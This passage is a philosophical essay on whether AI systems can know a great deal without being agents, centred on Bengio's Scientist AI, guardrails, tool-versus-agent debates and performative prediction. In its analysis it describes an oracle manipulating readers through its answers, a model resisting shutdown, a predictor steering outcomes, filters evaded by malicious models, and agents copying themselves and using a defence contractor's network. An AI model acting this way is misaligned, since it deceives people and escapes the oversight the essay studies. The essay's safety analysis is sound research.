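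Newell defined knowledge as whatever we ascribe to a system to explain how it pursues its goals, so by his definition nothing more would be necessary. But a hypothetical table could list the right first step for every goal in every situation. An engineer could calculate from it how often the "Book" button works, although no entry states this. If the railway then repaired the button, someone would have to correct a huge number of entries separately. R-Max plans from a table of what follows each action, so it would need only a few new numbers to update its choices for every goal.

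This is a reason to distinguish between information that someone could extract from a system and information that the system can use. Artificial knowledge requires that the system can use the information, but the theorem guarantees only that someone could extract it. In practice, the difference may matter less than it seems, because a table for all goals up to depth 51 would be far too large to build. A real system that handled so many goals would almost certainly have to work out its choices from a smaller body of information.

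### Is modelling outcomes the essence of agency?

If competence across a wide range of tasks requires a world model, perhaps agency consists in having one. *Agency as a functional kind* (*Mind & Language*, February 2026) argues that the essence of agency is the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions. This ability is meant to be "super-explanatory", roughly as the number of protons in a gold atom explains why all gold has the same density and melting point. The definition covers both organisms and machines.

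The theorem by Richens and colleagues gives this proposal some support, because it explains why capable agents of very different designs would have such models. But the proposal and the theorem have different requirements. The enormous table satisfies the theorem without modelling anything, so it would not be an agent under this proposal. A robot that could predict the results of only three movements might be an agent, although the theorem would not apply to it.

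The proposal also has to account for simpler creatures such as Burge's paramecium, which doesn't obviously represent what would happen if it swam the other way. A defender could deny that the paramecium acts, or could count some very basic form of anticipation as a model, but the more broadly "model" is understood, the less the definition excludes. It seems more plausible that modelling outcomes makes some agents flexible, and that less flexible agents can act without it.

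### Watching and intervening

Acting competently at many things takes knowledge of what actions lead to. Getting this knowledge may in turn take action, because observation often can't show what causes what. Suppose an engineer sees that a website's payment server and its login server are each slow half the time, and that in 90 per cent of minutes they are either both slow or both fast. Let X be 1 when payments are slow and Y be 1 when logins are slow. Perhaps slow payments hold up logins, so that X causes Y, or perhaps slow logins hold up payments, so that Y causes X. Either way, she would see the same thing:

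| | If X causes Y | If Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| She sees slow payments: chance of slow logins | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| She makes payments slow: chance of slow logins | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| She makes logins slow: chance of slow payments | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The pattern will fit both explanations equally well however long she watches. But she can test them by deliberately slowing the payment server in 20 randomly chosen minutes. Logins should be slow in about 18 of those minutes if a slow payment server causes slow logins, and in about 10 if it doesn't. In the second case, she would see 18 or more only about once in 5,000 such experiments. If heavy traffic were slowing both servers, deliberately slowing one would not slow the other.

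Other kinds of data can sometimes identify the cause without an experiment. If logins always slowed down a few seconds after payments did, she would have good reason to suspect the payment server. But the example includes no such data, so she has to intervene.

Even the highly competent agents in the theorem might not know which server slows the other. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan well if it knows how two variables will change together after each of its actions, even if it doesn't know which affects the other within a single step. This ignorance would matter if the agent's surroundings changed, for example if someone replaced the payment server. In an earlier paper, Richens and Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model. Adapting to new surroundings therefore takes more knowledge than pursuing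 new goals in the old ones.

### Inquiry as a form of action

Chai and Railton write that "inquiry is a form of agency, and agency is a form of inquiry." An agent acts because it expects something to happen. If something else happens, it learns that its picture of the world was wrong, so every action is also a small experiment. Learning from such surprises is one of the seven capacities they use to compare agents. They mention a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room by wandering around it, and AlphaZero, which played better as its developers removed human input.

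AlphaZero may be an unusually favourable example. It deals only with a board and a few rules, losing a game does almost no harm, and it can always start again. A medical system can't learn what a drug does by trying a million doses on patients. A system can also learn from its wrong predictions without acting. A weather forecaster who expects rain and sees sunshine can improve her model without influencing the weather, and pretraining adjusts a language model each time it predicts the wrong next word. Acting lets a system choose which prediction to test, and change one thing independently of its usual causes.

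Somebody else can do this for the learner. If the engineer reports that she slowed the payment server in 20 randomly chosen minutes and that logins slowed in 18 of them, readers can learn which server affects the other. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the text language models learn from contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences. A model that has to guess the ending of a sentence such as "She restarted the server, and logins recovered" is trained to predict the result of an action. Given the problem and the recovery, it can also learn to guess what she did. Chai and Railton themselves say that people acquire most of their knowledge, skills and goals from others.

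Records of actions can mislead a system that learns from them. Suppose engineers restart the payment server only when logins are already slowing down. Their logs will show many restarts followed by slow logins, and the system might conclude that restarting the server slows logins. The engineers know why they restarted it, but the logs may not include the reason. Records of actions are as useful as an experiment only if they include people's reasons for acting, or if people acted at random, as the engineer did when she chose her 20 minutes.

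Chai and Railton are therefore right about inquiry, at least when it concerns causes nobody has yet worked out, because finding them usually requires someone or something to intervene. The intervention may be an accident, such as a power cut that affects only one server. But it doesn't follow that whatever has the resulting knowledge must be an agent. A model given the engineer's report can identify which server slows the other without having touched either. If the company moves its website to new machines, though, the report may no longer be accurate, and someone will have to slow a server again to check.

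## Can a machine know a great deal without being an agent?

A model can learn from the engineer's report because somebody else ran the experiment. Perhaps engineers could take this further and build a machine that knows more than any person but leaves all the acting to others. Richens and colleagues proved that a system able to pursue many different goals must contain a model of its surroundings, but they did not prove that a system with such a model must pursue goals.

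Writers on AI safety call a machine that only answers questions an oracle. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed how to control and use one in "Thinking Inside the Box" (2012). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes this older work as taking a finished superintelligence and trying to contain it. But people have to read an oracle's answers to use them, so a contained oracle that wanted something could still choose answers that would lead its readers to provide it. Bengio and colleagues would rather train the machine so that it is very unlikely to want anything.

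### Three pillars of agency

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of today's neural networks, is the best-known advocate of building a machine that knows a great deal without being an agent. He told The Guardian that one can imagine "pure knowledge machines" with no self and no goals, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

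Bengio and colleagues define agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025 to build the system they propose, describes intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness as the three pillars of agency. The train-booking system has all of them to some extent. It can work out a route from a timetable, it has a browser and a payment card, and it keeps trying to get the traveller to Pune by ten. Without intelligence it would click at random, and without the browser and card it could describe a route but not book it. Without the goal, it would have no reason to choose one click over another. Bengio and colleagues therefore think removing one pillar is enough to prevent agency.

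Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but restricts actions and goals. It can only output probabilities and explanations, and its training is supposed to leave it without goals. Restricting both makes sense because neither restriction is complete. People act on answers, so a system that only answers questions still affects the world, and nobody can yet inspect a large network and confirm that it has no goals.

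Not everyone would accept this definition of agency. Burge counts a paramecium's swimming as action, though the paramecium has hardly any intelligence. Russell and Norvig's definition would make Scientist AI an agent too, since it takes in questions and puts out answers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly counts any oracle that interacts with a lasting world as an agent whose actions are texts, though one with less control than other agents. Bengio and colleagues could accept all this, because they are worried about machines that choose answers for their effects.

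A machine without goals could still help to design experiments. With the two slow servers, it could report that deliberately slowing one would be more informative than watching both, and the engineer could decide whether to do so. Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the risk of other AI systems' proposed actions. It would have to understand agents, including deceptive ones, without being one, just as a criminologist can predict burglaries without wanting to commit them.

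### Separating claims from facts

The 2026 version of the design concentrates on one component, the Predictor, which takes a question and some context and returns the probability that a statement is true. The design includes remedies for two ways that Bengio and colleagues suspect today's language models acquire unintended goals. The models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and developers then reward them for answers that people approve of.

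The developers would avoid imitation by sorting the training data before training the Predictor on it. They would enter direct measurements, computation results and proven theorems as facts, and almost everything else as a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The developers would record that the company said so on a certain day, which is true whether or not the product is safe.

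The Predictor then has to explain the records. For each claim, one of the explanations it considers must be that the claim is true. If the company calls its product safe, a consumer group calls it dangerous and a hospital reports 30 injuries, "the product is dangerous" helps to explain the injuries and the consumer group's statement. The company's wish to sell explains why it calls the product safe. A single fact can explain many claims, so Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn about the facts as well as about what people tend to say, though they present this as an assumption that needs testing.

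*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives this assumption some support. Each of its artificial training texts makes two claims, and if one is false, the other is likely to be false too. Someone who reads "Paris is in France. Lima is in" can expect "Peru" to follow, but would be less sure after "Paris is in Japan. Lima is in". A model therefore predicts the second claim better if it can distinguish true first claims from false ones, and small models trained on such texts came to represent truth internally. *Epistemic Goggles* (2026) describes planting claims in a model while training it to remember where they came from. It reports that on one set of questions about a planted claim, the model cited the source in 79 per cent of the answers in which it resisted the claim, and never cited it on neutral questions. Neither experiment tested Scientist AI, but both suggest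 that a network can represent a claim separately from whether it is true.

### A wish to survive

Suppose a mountain hut's logbook contains the entry "I want to live. I'll do whatever it takes to get down." An ordinary language model trained on this entry learns what people tend to write after such words. If a scaffold later passes the model a message saying that an operator will switch it off at five, the model may output what somebody who wanted to live would write next, and the scaffold may carry that out.

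Scientist AI could not take in the entry "I want to live" as written, because the sentence is neither true nor false until someone specifies who "I" is. It would instead take in the statement that a hiker named Meyer wrote these words in the hut's logbook on 3 February. The Predictor can be certain of that statement, but it has to work out why Meyer wrote the words.

Suppose that 5 per cent of the hikers who sign the book in February are in serious trouble, that 40 per cent of those write something like this, and that 1 per cent of the others do so as a joke. Out of 1,000 hikers, 20 would then write it in earnest and 9.5 as a joke, so the probability that Meyer was in trouble is 20 divided by 29.5, or about 68 per cent. This is a Bayesian posterior, the probability of something given the evidence. The Predictor might then use it to estimate how likely Meyer was to leave a heavy rucksack behind.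 These estimates treat Meyer's wish to survive as a cause of what Meyer did, and training never rewards the Predictor for writing what Meyer would have written.

The Predictor still has the information needed to imitate Meyer, however. Bengio and colleagues argue that one could recover an ordinary language model's predictions from it by asking which word comes next in a text. A careless developer could do this repeatedly and have a scaffold act on the resulting text. Sorting the data prevents the Predictor from adopting Meyer's wish by default, but it can't prevent someone else from using predictions about Meyer to act on that wish.

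### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues address the second source of goals, the reward for approval, with what they call consequence-invariant training. The developers fix the data in advance and train the Predictor to come as close as possible to the Bayesian posterior for that data. They never score it on what happens after people use its answers. They must not reward it for pleasing users, or choose between two trained versions by how many users came back. They also must not pick the version whose forecasts proved most accurate after release, since a forecast can come true by influencing events. If they later learn what its answers led to, they can add this to the data for a new training run, as they would any other observation.

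The Predictor may still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers. A question such as "If you tell the minister that the bridge is unsafe, will she close it?" has a correct probability like any other. Training can penalise a wrong estimate of that probability, but it can't use the fact that she closed the bridge as a reason to penalise an answer.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, by symmetry. In their example, a marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. If the Predictor announces any chance from 25 to 75 per cent that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the actual chance. All such forecasts are accurate, so requiring only accuracy would leave the Predictor free to steer the marker. To bring it to +5, the Predictor would have to favour steps to the right at both +3 and −3. But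 left and right are otherwise interchangeable, and a consequence-invariant Predictor must treat mirror images alike. If it announces 70 per cent for "right" at +3, it must announce 70 per cent for "left" at −3, so it can't steer the marker to +5 from every position.

It could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the protection is only as strong as the symmetries in the situation. This is a serious limitation outside toy examples, because a future in which the Predictor's owners buy it more computers probably has no mirror image. In practice, the simple ban on rewarding consequences may provide more protection than the mathematical definition, and how the two are related is still an open question.

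### The scaffold and the guardrail

A separate scaffold, which people can read and audit, carries out any actions the system needs, such as searching a database. Before releasing an answer or carrying out a proposed action, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without that answer or action. Lu and Bengio describe a scaffold that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and fixed rules determine whether to go ahead, ask a person or stop.

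The rule for releasing an answer compares the log-odds of harm with and without the release. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 if the system withholds an answer and 3 in 1,000 if it releases it. Releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by about 1.1, so with a threshold of 0.5 the system would withhold it. This rule takes consequences into account, but the designers have written it down where others can check it. The whole system may be an agent, even if the Predictor inside it is not.

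The rule also assumes that giving no answer is safe, which would be wrong for a system that warns pilots of a collision. And a hundred answers could each stay just below the threshold but together add up to a large risk. Bengio and colleagues assume that an ideal Predictor behind the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable, and leave it to future designers to show this for a real system.

### What the safety theorem bounds

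With unlimited computing power, the Predictor is supposed to reach the Bayesian posterior exactly. But a real one will always fall short, and some of its errors could be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues count a Predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a limit that the designers have chosen. Their theorem bounds the probability that training has produced such a Predictor at any given step:

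probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The definition of R groups Predictors by their overall error, which is how far they are from the posterior overall. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the networks are still random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

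The proof takes a few lines if we assume that C exists, so the argument depends on whether C and R are both small. Bengio and colleagues think R is small because serious harm would require many errors that fit together. In their example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If the chance of each error were 1 in 100 and the errors were independent, the chance of making all of them would be 1 in 10^20,000. They think C is small because training never rewards a Predictor for doing harm, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident.

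The figure of 10^20,000 is only an illustration, as they say, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network's errors are often far from independent. A Predictor that had learned to treat flattery as harmless might misjudge all 10,000 messages because of that one mistake. Nobody can currently calculate C or R. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any would not prove it. If C were a billion in the example above, the theorem would still be true but would guarantee nothing.

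Bengio and colleagues' theorem also doesn't cover harm from honest ignorance, misuse by people, hostile inputs, several Predictors interacting, or agents that somebody builds on top of one. It counts only the hazards that the available data reveal. Bengio and colleagues also list requirements for sorting claims from facts but don't give a finished method. This is a serious gap, because the whole argument starts from data already sorted this way. Even a thermometer reading usually reaches a database because someone reported it, so the sorting program would have to decide whether to record the temperature or the report.

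### Could it acquire goals anyway?

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes it as debated, and not at all obvious, whether every sufficiently capable system must be an agent. Having more resources and continuing to run may be useful to any system with a lasting aim. One could object that accurate prediction is such an aim, and that a Predictor might seek more computers in order to predict better. Bengio and colleagues reply that more computers would not improve the Predictor's score in training, since its data are fixed and nothing that happens after release counts. The Predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes a long-term plan harder to carry out.

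This answers the worry that training would reward such plans, but a network could also develop goals that nobody rewarded, as a side effect of learning to predict well. To model a scheming person, the network may need some part that works out schemes, and it might not use that part only to model the person. Bengio and colleagues rely on the theorem here. They argue that hidden goals would do serious harm only by producing many coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare.

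They also make the Predictor's reasoning easier to inspect. A component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, much as a mathematician might sketch a proof before judging a conjecture, and the Predictor estimates how probable each one is. A plan that the system put into words would appear among these statements. But they concede that beliefs the system never puts into words could stay hidden. Friedl and colleagues' proof that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honest reports suggests that this problem will be hard to solve.

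The Explainer may, awkwardly, pass Butlin's test for agency. The Predictor alone would presumably fail, because its answers in training don't affect what it sees next. But the Explainer learns to propose statements because of what the Predictor can conclude from them, which looks like sensitivity to instrumental value within a single answer. Bengio and colleagues would also let a trained component choose searches and other tools, as long as success means better predictions. If it learned to do one search for the sake of another, it would have a goal in Butlin's sense, though only the goal of finding something out. This need not be dangerous, but the system would then be free of goals only in the sense that it has no preference about what happens in the world.

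### Can judgement be separated from intelligence?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue against the plan to use Scientist AI as a guardrail. They studied filters that check a language model's inputs or outputs. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, they proved that for some models, no filter much faster than the model can identify the prompts that will lead to harm. They also proved that a malicious model could produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They conclude that a system's judgement has to be part of its intelligence and can't be supplied by a separate filter.

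Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would still use an untrusted system if the guardrail monitoring it were just as intelligent. Bengio himself has said that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. One possible answer is that checking a plan is often easier than thinking of it, as with a crossword, but the proofs by Ball and colleagues concern cases in which checking is hard.

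These proofs show that no filter can work for every possible model, but they leave open whether filters can work for the models people build. Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their main proof behave in contrived ways. Still, even an honest Predictor would not help if it couldn't distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones. If 1 in 1,000 outputs of a certain kind were harmful, it could only report a risk of 0.1 per cent for each, and the guardrail would have to release all of them or none.

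Ball and colleagues add that in some situations nobody can judge how harmful an action is without carrying it out, so agency is sometimes indispensable. The first part is plausible, since doctors discover some side effects of a drug only by giving it to patients. But a guardrail with goals of its own would also have to cause the harm to discover it. The doctors need a small, careful trial, which people can run and whose results a Predictor can learn from. The objection therefore shows that somebody has to act, but not that the machine with the knowledge must do it.

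### From a design to a machine

The 2026 paper contains definitions and proofs but no experiments with a trained Predictor. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that the immediate goal was a guardrail for existing models and that LawZero had not settled on a final product. In September, the governments of Canada and Germany committed 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November.

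Even a successful demonstration would not settle whether people will want a machine that only predicts. *From AGI to ASI* points to economic pressure to reduce human oversight, and forecasts that the systems with the greatest impact will be fully autonomous agents. That pressure could make Scientist AI rare even if it can be built.

The proposal makes a good case that extensive knowledge without agency is coherent. The Bayesian posterior gives a probability for every answer, including answers about what people want and what each action would cause, but it does not rank any outcome as better than another. Newell would deny that anything without goals has knowledge, but a machine that could use these probabilities to answer questions would have vast artificial knowledge. It is much less certain that such a machine is feasible. A real Predictor can only approximate the posterior, and although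 Bengio and colleagues have given reasons to expect that it would not acquire goals, nobody has yet trained one to test this.

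## What turns a predictor into an agent?

Even if somebody does train a predictor that has no goals, another programmer could build a system around it that pursues one, and would need only a few lines of code. In pseudocode, the train-booking system looks something like this:

```
goal = "the traveller is in Pune by ten on Friday evening"
log = empty
repeat until the goal is met:
    action = the model's answer to "Given this goal and this log,
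             which action would best achieve the goal?"
    result = carry out action
    add action and result to log
```

The question in the loop asks about a matter of fact, so a machine that only answers questions could answer it. If the machine can output only probabilities, the code can go through the available clicks, ask how likely the traveller is to reach Pune in time after each one, and pick the click with the highest figure. Three turns of the loop might go like this:

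| Turn | Log before the turn | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | Search for trains to Pune on Friday evening | The 17:10 and the 18:10 both have seats |
| 2 | The search and its results | Book the 17:10 | The last seat has just gone |
| 3 | The search and the failed booking | Book the 18:10 | The website confirms the seat |

The programmer has added a goal and affordances, which correspond to two of LawZero's three pillars of agency, as well as memory and repetition. Repetition lets the system continue after its first search. The log is its memory, and without it every turn would begin like the first, so the system would search for trains forever.

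None of this gives the model new knowledge. The numbers it learned in training are the same after the third turn as before the first. The system's new information, that the 17:10 is full, is in the log.

### Tools that advise and agents that act

The programmer Jaan Tallinn described such a loop long before language models could run one. In an edited email exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagined a program that would predict the consequences of possible actions and only report them. Tallinn replied that this would be unstable because anyone could connect a "trivial 'master' program" to the predictor. The master program might, for example, repeatedly query it for which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless they manage to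 connect the car to it, which he thought was neither easy nor tempting.

Karnofsky (2012) developed the idea in a post criticising the Singularity Institute, which wanted to make future AI safe by giving it the right goals. He described a tool as software that calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then summarises the calculation for the user. An agent does the same calculation and then executes the action. Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so he concluded that they could leave out the execution. He thought a very capable AI that only advised people would be far safer than one that acted on goals somebody had tried to get right.

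It takes some restraint to keep a program from acting on its own answers. In the comments on Karnofsky's post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator describes routinely letting a program act on its answers, with as little human input as possible, once those answers are reliable. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might recommend this change itself. If the traveller asks for the best plan for reaching Pune, the plan can use anything she has, including the software, so the best plan may well be to let the program watch for cancellations and rebook.

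In 2016, the writer Gwern Branwen replied to Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen argued first that systems that act would be more useful, since people want results rather than advice on how to get them. People also slow a system down. If human approval takes half the time of each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. People make mistakes, too. In chess tournaments that allowed computer help, human players at first chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 human errors, including slips of the mouse, decided more and more games.

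Branwen also argued that acting systems would learn better, because they could choose what to learn from. Suppose an engineer wants to find the load, between 0 and 1,000 requests a second, at which a server fails. If she can only watch loads that arrive at random, she may need about a thousand observations to find the limit to within one request. If she can set the load herself, she can try 500, then 250 or 750, and keep halving the range, which takes about ten tests.

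This second argument makes a weaker case against tools than it seems to. Branwen counts many things as actions, including a network's choice of which parts of an input to focus on. A system could do all of that, and choose its own experiments, while aiming only at better predictions. Bengio and his colleagues would allow parts of Scientist AI to do this. Branwen also points out that an agent can always do as well as a tool by taking no actions except answering. That is true of the best possible agent, but an agent that a company trained to sell tickets may give worse advice than a timetable.

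Developments since then have mostly supported Branwen's view on usefulness. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reports that by January 2026 AI systems could plan and host a live event, win strategy-based video games, and finish software tasks that take experts nearly five hours. Later systems have managed longer tasks. One model, Kimi K2.5, could direct up to 100 subordinate agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on AI risk, gives the commercial reason that users want agents.

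The record on learning is more mixed. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, and became superhuman only by playing against itself. But language models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting fixed texts, as a tool would, and were trained on tasks with many steps only later. Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents is also now a setting in many agents. For example, flight-booking software that waits for the customer to approve the fare is a tool until she approves it.

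### Forecasts that change the outcome

Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, affects traffic without driving a car, because many drivers follow the routes it displays. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, if a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make the borrower more likely to default.

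*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide from the forecast whether to withdraw their money. In a simplified version, a forecast below 0.5 reassures them, and a run then has probability 0.1. A forecast of 0.5 or more alarms them, and a run then has probability 0.9. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would both be accurate, so even complete knowledge of the bank and its customers wouldn't determine which one the AI should publish. The choice largely determines whether the bank survives, so the AI acts on the bank by publishing a forecast.

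Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards for such forecasts. Let f(p) be the chance of a run once the newspaper has published p, and let L(p, q) be the average error of the forecast p when the true chance is q. A forecast p is stable, or optimal, if the following holds for every alternative p′:

stable: L(p, f(p)) ≤ L(p′, f(p))

optimal: L(p, f(p)) ≤ L(p′, f(p′))

The test for stability compares every forecast against the world that p produced, whereas the test for optimality compares each forecast against the world it would produce. A forecast can therefore do well on the optimality test by making the world easier to predict.

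Retraining a model on what happened after its last forecasts tends to lead to stable forecasts. If the newspaper's AI starts by publishing 0.3, runs follow 10 per cent of the time, and after retraining it publishes 0.1 and stays there. If it starts at 0.7, it ends up at 0.9, so the final forecast depends on the first.

Retraining doesn't always settle on one forecast. Suppose instead that a high forecast prompts the government to rescue the bank, which lowers the chance of a run to 0.1, while a low forecast leaves it at 0.9. No forecast is accurate, and retraining alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that a large class of learning methods still reaches a stable solution if the methods can randomise. Here, the AI could publish a forecast just below 0.5 on a random half of the days and just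 above 0.5 on the rest. Runs would then occur half the time, and hardly any single forecast would have done better in hindsight.

Rewarding a forecaster for low error, measured after publication, favours different forecasts. In the original example, 0.1 and 0.9 tie, with an average squared error of 0.09 each. But suppose alarmed customers cause a run with probability 0.99. The average error of publishing 0.99 is then only about 0.01, because a nearly certain event is easy to predict, so this reward favours the forecast that ruins the bank. The reward can even favour an inaccurate forecast, as in Perdomo and colleagues' example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 66 per cent plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 per cent. Only a forecast of 70 per cent is accurate. But a forecast of 77 per cent has a slightly smaller average error,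 0.207 instead of 0.210, although the chance of heads is then only 71 per cent. The error is smaller because the exaggerated forecast makes heads slightly more likely, which makes the coin easier to predict.

A predictor can influence an outcome without pursuing it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes how the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved. The formula had no goal. A better test of pursuit is to change the circumstances and see which result the system still brings about. Suppose the bank's customers change, so that reassured ones now cause a run with probability 0.01 and alarmed ones with probability 0.9. A forecaster continually trained towards the smallest error after publication would switch to forecasting 0.01 and start preventing runs instead of causing them, so it was pursuing predictability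 rather than runs. A forecaster that had reached a high forecast through retraining would stay high, at 0.9. Only the first forecaster has a goal under the definition of goal-directedness as bringing about a state across changing circumstances.

Telling a predictor from an agent requires looking at how training or the surrounding code selected the predictions, because comparing them with outcomes may not reveal the difference. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can actively shape events and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes.

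Bengio and colleagues therefore give this choice to the scaffold, which searches for numbers that the Predictor would still output after accounting for the effect of publishing them. If there are several, the scaffold applies a written rule, such as choosing the safest. If there are none, it can choose the number that comes closest to meeting the condition. A rule that favours fewer bank runs does steer towards an outcome, but people can read the rule and change it.

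### Model, scaffold or system?

With such a rule, the goal is in the scaffold and the knowledge is in the Predictor, so it isn't obvious that either is the agent. The train-booking loop has the same problem. Its scaffold contains the goal and carries out the clicks, but has no knowledge of trains. The model chooses the clicks, but it would choose them equally well for a different goal, such as avoiding Pune.

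The pursuit of a seat seems to belong to the whole system rather than to the model or the scaffold, because it continues when either part is replaced. Suppose that after the second turn the developer swaps the model for another company's. The new model receives the log, which records that the 17:10 is full, and outputs "Book the 18:10." The developer could also rewrite the scaffold in a different programming language without disrupting the booking. We talk about people in the same way when we say that a person booked a ticket, not that her memory or her fingers did.

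However, it can be hard to say what the whole is. Arbel and colleagues imagine a man who lets an AI model improve his internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a second company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap models to examine nearby networks. Months later, the FBI tells him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network. It is unclear how many agents were involved. Arbel and colleagues argue that neither a model nor a single running copy of it is a reliable unit, because copies may share one goal or work against one another. They propose a new kind of company that people own and AIs run. The AIs in control would need the company's money and computers for their goals, so Arbel and colleagues expect them to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and each company to behave like a single agent in time. Nobody has tested this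 prediction, but if it is right, the agent would be whatever group of parts had come to work towards the same goals.

### The character in the text

The agent may also be a character that the language model produces. Given the first page of a ghost story, the model continues in the voice of a frightened narrator, and given a conversation with a booking clerk, it continues as the clerk. In 2022, a writer using the name janus proposed that such models are simulators. On this view, training on text teaches a network something like the laws by which people in texts speak and behave, and the network applies these laws to whichever character the text suggests. The clerk may want to find the traveller a seat, but the network does not have that goal, just as the laws of physics have no goal for where a ball lands.

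Murray Shanahan and two colleagues defended a similar view in 2023, using the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A model that says it has thought of an object may not have settled on one. If it is asked to reveal the object several times from the same point in the game, it may name a different object each time, always one that fits the answers so far. A conversation may likewise leave open a range of characters that the model could be playing.

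The view is a better fit for models trained only to predict text than for those now in use. Developers also train current models by reinforcement, often on tasks with many steps, and according to Butlin this can give a network goals of its own. Recent evidence also suggests that the network affects what its characters do. In the experiment reported in *ANIMASK* (2026), language models took over the characters partway through 40 stories from books and scripts. At each of 3,846 decisions, the researchers compared the model's action in character with what the same model did without the character's description. In about three-quarters of cases, the action chosen without the description was one that the character would accept. Where the two actions differed, the one chosen without the description was more cautious. The replayed stories also departed from the originals in the same direction, becoming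 flatter and cooler and leaving their conflicts unresolved.

The three cases in four are weak evidence, because anybody might make many of the choices in a story, such as answering a greeting. The shared drift toward caution is stronger evidence, because a pure simulator should follow a reckless character as readily as a careful one. A defender of the simulator view could answer that the caution belongs to another character, the helpful assistant that developers train these models to play. That may be so, but if one role affects all the others, it is hard to distinguish from a disposition of the network itself.

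Another objection is that simulating an action can amount to performing it. A simulated storm produces no real rain, but a simulated chess player's moves are real moves, and if the simulated clerk orders a ticket through the scaffold, the traveller gets a ticket. Similarly, an actor who drinks wine on stage really drinks it. We say the actor drank it because the actor has reasons for being on stage, such as wages. If the network has no reasons of its own, we can't credit it with the clerk's action on the same grounds. We would then have to say that either the clerk acted, despite being fictional, or the whole system did.

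### Arrangement or ingredient?

One can read all this as showing that agency comes from how parts are arranged, and that none of the parts has to be an agent. In a system that books trains, for example, a line of text can supply the goal, a predictor the knowledge and a browser the means, while the loop connects them. On this reading, a single line of code separates Karnofsky's tool from an agent, and the same model can be part of either.

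On the other reading, the loop can only use agency that some part of the system already has. The traveller supplied the goal, and the model learned to find means to ends from texts that people wrote. Anandi Hattiangadi, who denies that language models have beliefs, desires or intentions, would presumably say that prompting one repeatedly doesn't give it any. Someone who thinks that reinforcement learning does give a network goals would expect the model to have agency before anyone wrote the loop.

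The two readings differ on whether an agent remains after the developer takes away the browser and the payment card. If agency is an arrangement, removing them takes the agent apart and leaves a model that knows about trains. If agency is an ingredient and training has put it into the model, the model is still an agent, just as a traveller locked in a room without a telephone is.

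## Can a machine be an agent if people set its goals?

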